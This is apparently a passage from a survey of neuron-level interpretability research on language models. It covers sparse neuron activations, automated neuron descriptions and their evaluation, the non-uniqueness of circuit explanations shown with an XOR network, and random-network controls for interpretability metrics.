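*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026) applies a more direct prediction test to the neurons of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of this model contains many small MLPs, called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token.

Setting the weakest 92.2% of the chosen experts' activations to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence came from activations above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd, so a useful description mainly has to cover those extremes.

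They then traced which earlier neurons caused each strong activation and which later neurons used it, and grouped activations with similar connections into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode or one mode with nearly all the causal effect. For example, one neuron for Colorado also had a rare mode for tornadoes. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

AI agents wrote a description of each neuron. Given that description, another model could distinguish passages in which the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. This task is easier than finding a neuron's activations in ordinary text. Suppose that a neuron fires strongly in one passage out of 1,000, and that the model is wrong 5% of the time whether or not the neuron fires. Among 100,000 passages, it would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 4,995, so the neuron would fire strongly in fewer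 than 2% of the flagged passages. Random text also rarely includes near misses, such as a passage about another ship when the neuron fires on passages about the *Titanic*.

Another test also required predicting the size of each activation. Tigges and colleagues switched a neuron off, which harmed the model's predictions, and then replaced its strong activations with values simulated from the description. This repaired 73% of the repairable damage. If switching off a neuron raises the loss by 0.010 and the best possible replacement would recover 0.008, the simulation recovers about 0.006. This result is better evidence than the 95%, because the test weights each error by how much it affects the model's predictions.

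Text written from the descriptions also activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. A description can therefore identify what activates a neuron, even beyond the examples its author had. But this result doesn't show whether the neuron stays inactive on other text.

### From clear neurons to an explained model

The sparsity result came from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It allowed loss to rise by 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model had to keep for each token. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons kept fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number kept rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose with model size in the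 three other families of dense models (models without separate experts).

| Family | Sizes | Neurons kept per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

Part of the increase may come from the study setting its limit as a percentage of each model's loss. A 2.9% rise is 0.087 nats for a model with a loss of 3 nats, but 0.058 nats for one with a loss of 2. Larger models usually have a lower loss, so they had to stay within a tighter absolute limit. Still, anyone explaining a prediction has to deal with the number of active neurons, not their share of the total, and nobody can read 286,000 neuron descriptions, even if each one is clear.

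The share of neurons kept also depends on which neurons we count. Tigges and colleagues kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the experts chosen for each token, or 7.8%, but they also kept all of a shared expert that is always active. Counting that expert, inneratom-ai calculates that the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons. When all the neurons are ranked together, keeping 12% gives the same rise in loss.

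The router can also make expert neurons look clearer. Each expert receives only certain tokens, so its neurons may appear selective partly because the router has already sorted the text. In two other mixture-of-experts models, the neurons looked almost as selective when inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead. The effect may be weaker in the model Tigges and colleagues studied, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself.

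Another objection is that a description may work on ordinary documents but not on jailbreaks, gibberish or patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that safety researchers care most about unexpected behaviour in unfamiliar situations, and proposes that an explanation should predict the model's behaviour better than just reading the prompt does.

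The second part of Shone and Dunlap's work offers some evidence on a similar question. Without any labelled examples, they selected neurons to detect harmful text. These neurons generally did better than keyword or similarity search, which use only the text, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons' output vectors steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did. The neurons also helped show that most of the tested methods for making a model "unlearn" hazardous knowledge appear to hide it instead of removing it. An auditor can therefore use neurons without a complete explanation of the model.

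A complete explanation would also have to cover how the neurons interact. In Arora and colleagues' agreement task, about 200 neurons were enough, but preserving more than 80% of the effect took about 100,000 connections between neurons. They acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and call for better ways to group them. *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* argues that neurons and learned features are both inadequate as basic units, and proposes a different decomposition that it reports is more accurate and stable.

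### Several explanations of the same network

Fixing the weights removes the ambiguity between equivalent networks, but a network can still have several explanations. For example, two ReLU neurons are enough to compute XOR, which is on when exactly one of two inputs is on. Their activations are ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), and the network's output is the first activation minus twice the second.

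| Inputs | First neuron | Second neuron | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Two different accounts of the neurons fit every row of the table. One analyst says that the first neuron detects "at least one input is on", the second detects "both are on", and the output is on when only the first condition is true. Another says that the first neuron already computes XOR, with an activation of 1 meaning "yes" and both 0 and 2 meaning "no", and that the output passes on this result.

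We can decide between the two analysts' accounts by intervening on the first neuron. Suppose the inputs are 0, 0 but we set the first neuron to 2, its value when both inputs are on. The output becomes 2, which counts as on. The first analyst predicted this, because the first neuron now signals "at least one" while the second does not signal "both". The second analyst predicted "off", because they read a value of 2 as "no".

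Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, checked whether tests like these always leave only one explanation. They trained networks small enough that they could list every candidate, including an XOR network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. That network has 18 connections, so there are at most 262,144 ways to choose which ones to keep.

They tried two common strategies. In the one that starts from the network, they first looked for circuits that reproduce its behaviour on their own, then for logic gates that match the activations of each circuit's neurons. They found many circuits that made no errors, and several valid interpretations of a single circuit.

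Researchers started with an algorithm and looked for neurons that could represent its intermediate steps. To test a match, they replaced those neurons' activations with values from another input, made the same change to the algorithm's variables, and checked whether the outputs agreed. They tried only two candidate algorithms for XOR, and each matched perfectly in several places in the network.

Some of this ambiguity is harmless. If one layer computes "at least one" and "both" and the next layer copies the results, the same algorithm matches both layers. Méloux and colleagues count explanations as incompatible when they place an algorithm in different parts of a network, but here both would be correct. Two different algorithms with perfect scores conflict more seriously. XOR has only four possible inputs, so there are few chances to prove an explanation wrong. A language model offers far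 more chances, but it also has vastly more possible circuits, too many for anyone to check.

This resembles the problem in Boltzmann machines more closely than polysemanticity does. In both cases, several descriptions meet the same standard, and we cannot choose between them by collecting more data of the same kind. But we can record and change every activation in a fixed network, whereas data from a Boltzmann machine never include the hidden states. The ambiguity in the network comes from the standard for a good explanation, which researchers can make stricter.

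Arora and colleagues' experiment shows the same problem on a larger scale. Circuits of neurons and circuits of SAE features explained subject-verb agreement about equally well with similar numbers of units, so we cannot determine from the faithfulness score alone which units the model "really" uses. Their completeness score shows that the rest of the model performs poorly without the circuit. This makes an entirely separate second circuit unlikely, but does not rule out alternatives that overlap with the first.

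Méloux and colleagues discuss whether an explanation has to be unique. Any explanation that lets someone predict or control a model may be good enough if that is their only goal. Someone who wants to understand how the model works has more reason to want a single explanation, and could require explanations to meet stricter criteria or pass several kinds of test.

### Random networks as a control

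A description can also predict a unit's activations well even when the network has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on the residual streams of Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on those of versions of these models with random weights. Some of these versions used the original weights from before training, while others used random numbers with the same mean and variance as the trained weights.

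For each SAE, they sampled 100 features and had a language model describe what activates them. The model then used each description to judge whether marked tokens in a passage activate the feature. In many settings, the descriptions scored about as well for random models as for trained ones. The results overlapped in Pythia-6.9B but differed more in small models such as Pythia-70M.

The likely explanation is that even a random network preserves some of the structure of its input. It represents a word with the same vector each time, and its random layers usually turn similar inputs into similar outputs. An SAE can therefore find a feature that responds to one word, and "fires on this word" describes that feature accurately. In a control condition, Heap and colleagues gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared, and the scores fell to about chance.

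The features did differ in how widely their activity was spread over different tokens, which Heap and colleagues also measured. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a greater variety of tokens, as we would expect if they represented more abstract concepts. In random models, most features responded mainly to one or a few tokens, even in later layers. The average score of the descriptions did not reflect this difference.

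This problem is separate from polysemanticity and non-identifiability. A feature of a random network can have one clear meaning, and its description can be right about when it fires. The description misleads only if we take it as evidence of something the model has learned. The same applies to descriptions of neurons, so an accuracy of 95% would be more informative if reported with the score for the same architecture with random weights. A random network is less likely to pass tests of a neuron's effect on the output, because its output is meaningless.

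However, they are not a complete safeguard. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) includes causal analyses among the methods that can produce plausible explanations of random networks. The title refers to a study in which neuroscientists showed a dead salmon pictures of people in social situations while scanning its brain. Standard analyses at the time reported regions of its brain that predicted social emotions.

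The paper recommends treating an explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers would first check whether the available evidence could distinguish the explanation from specific alternatives, then test it against them and state how uncertain it is. For the cat-and-car neuron, "cats and cars" and "V shapes" predict the same response to many pictures but different responses to a flame or a round-faced cat, so an experimenter could use pictures of those to choose between the two explanations.
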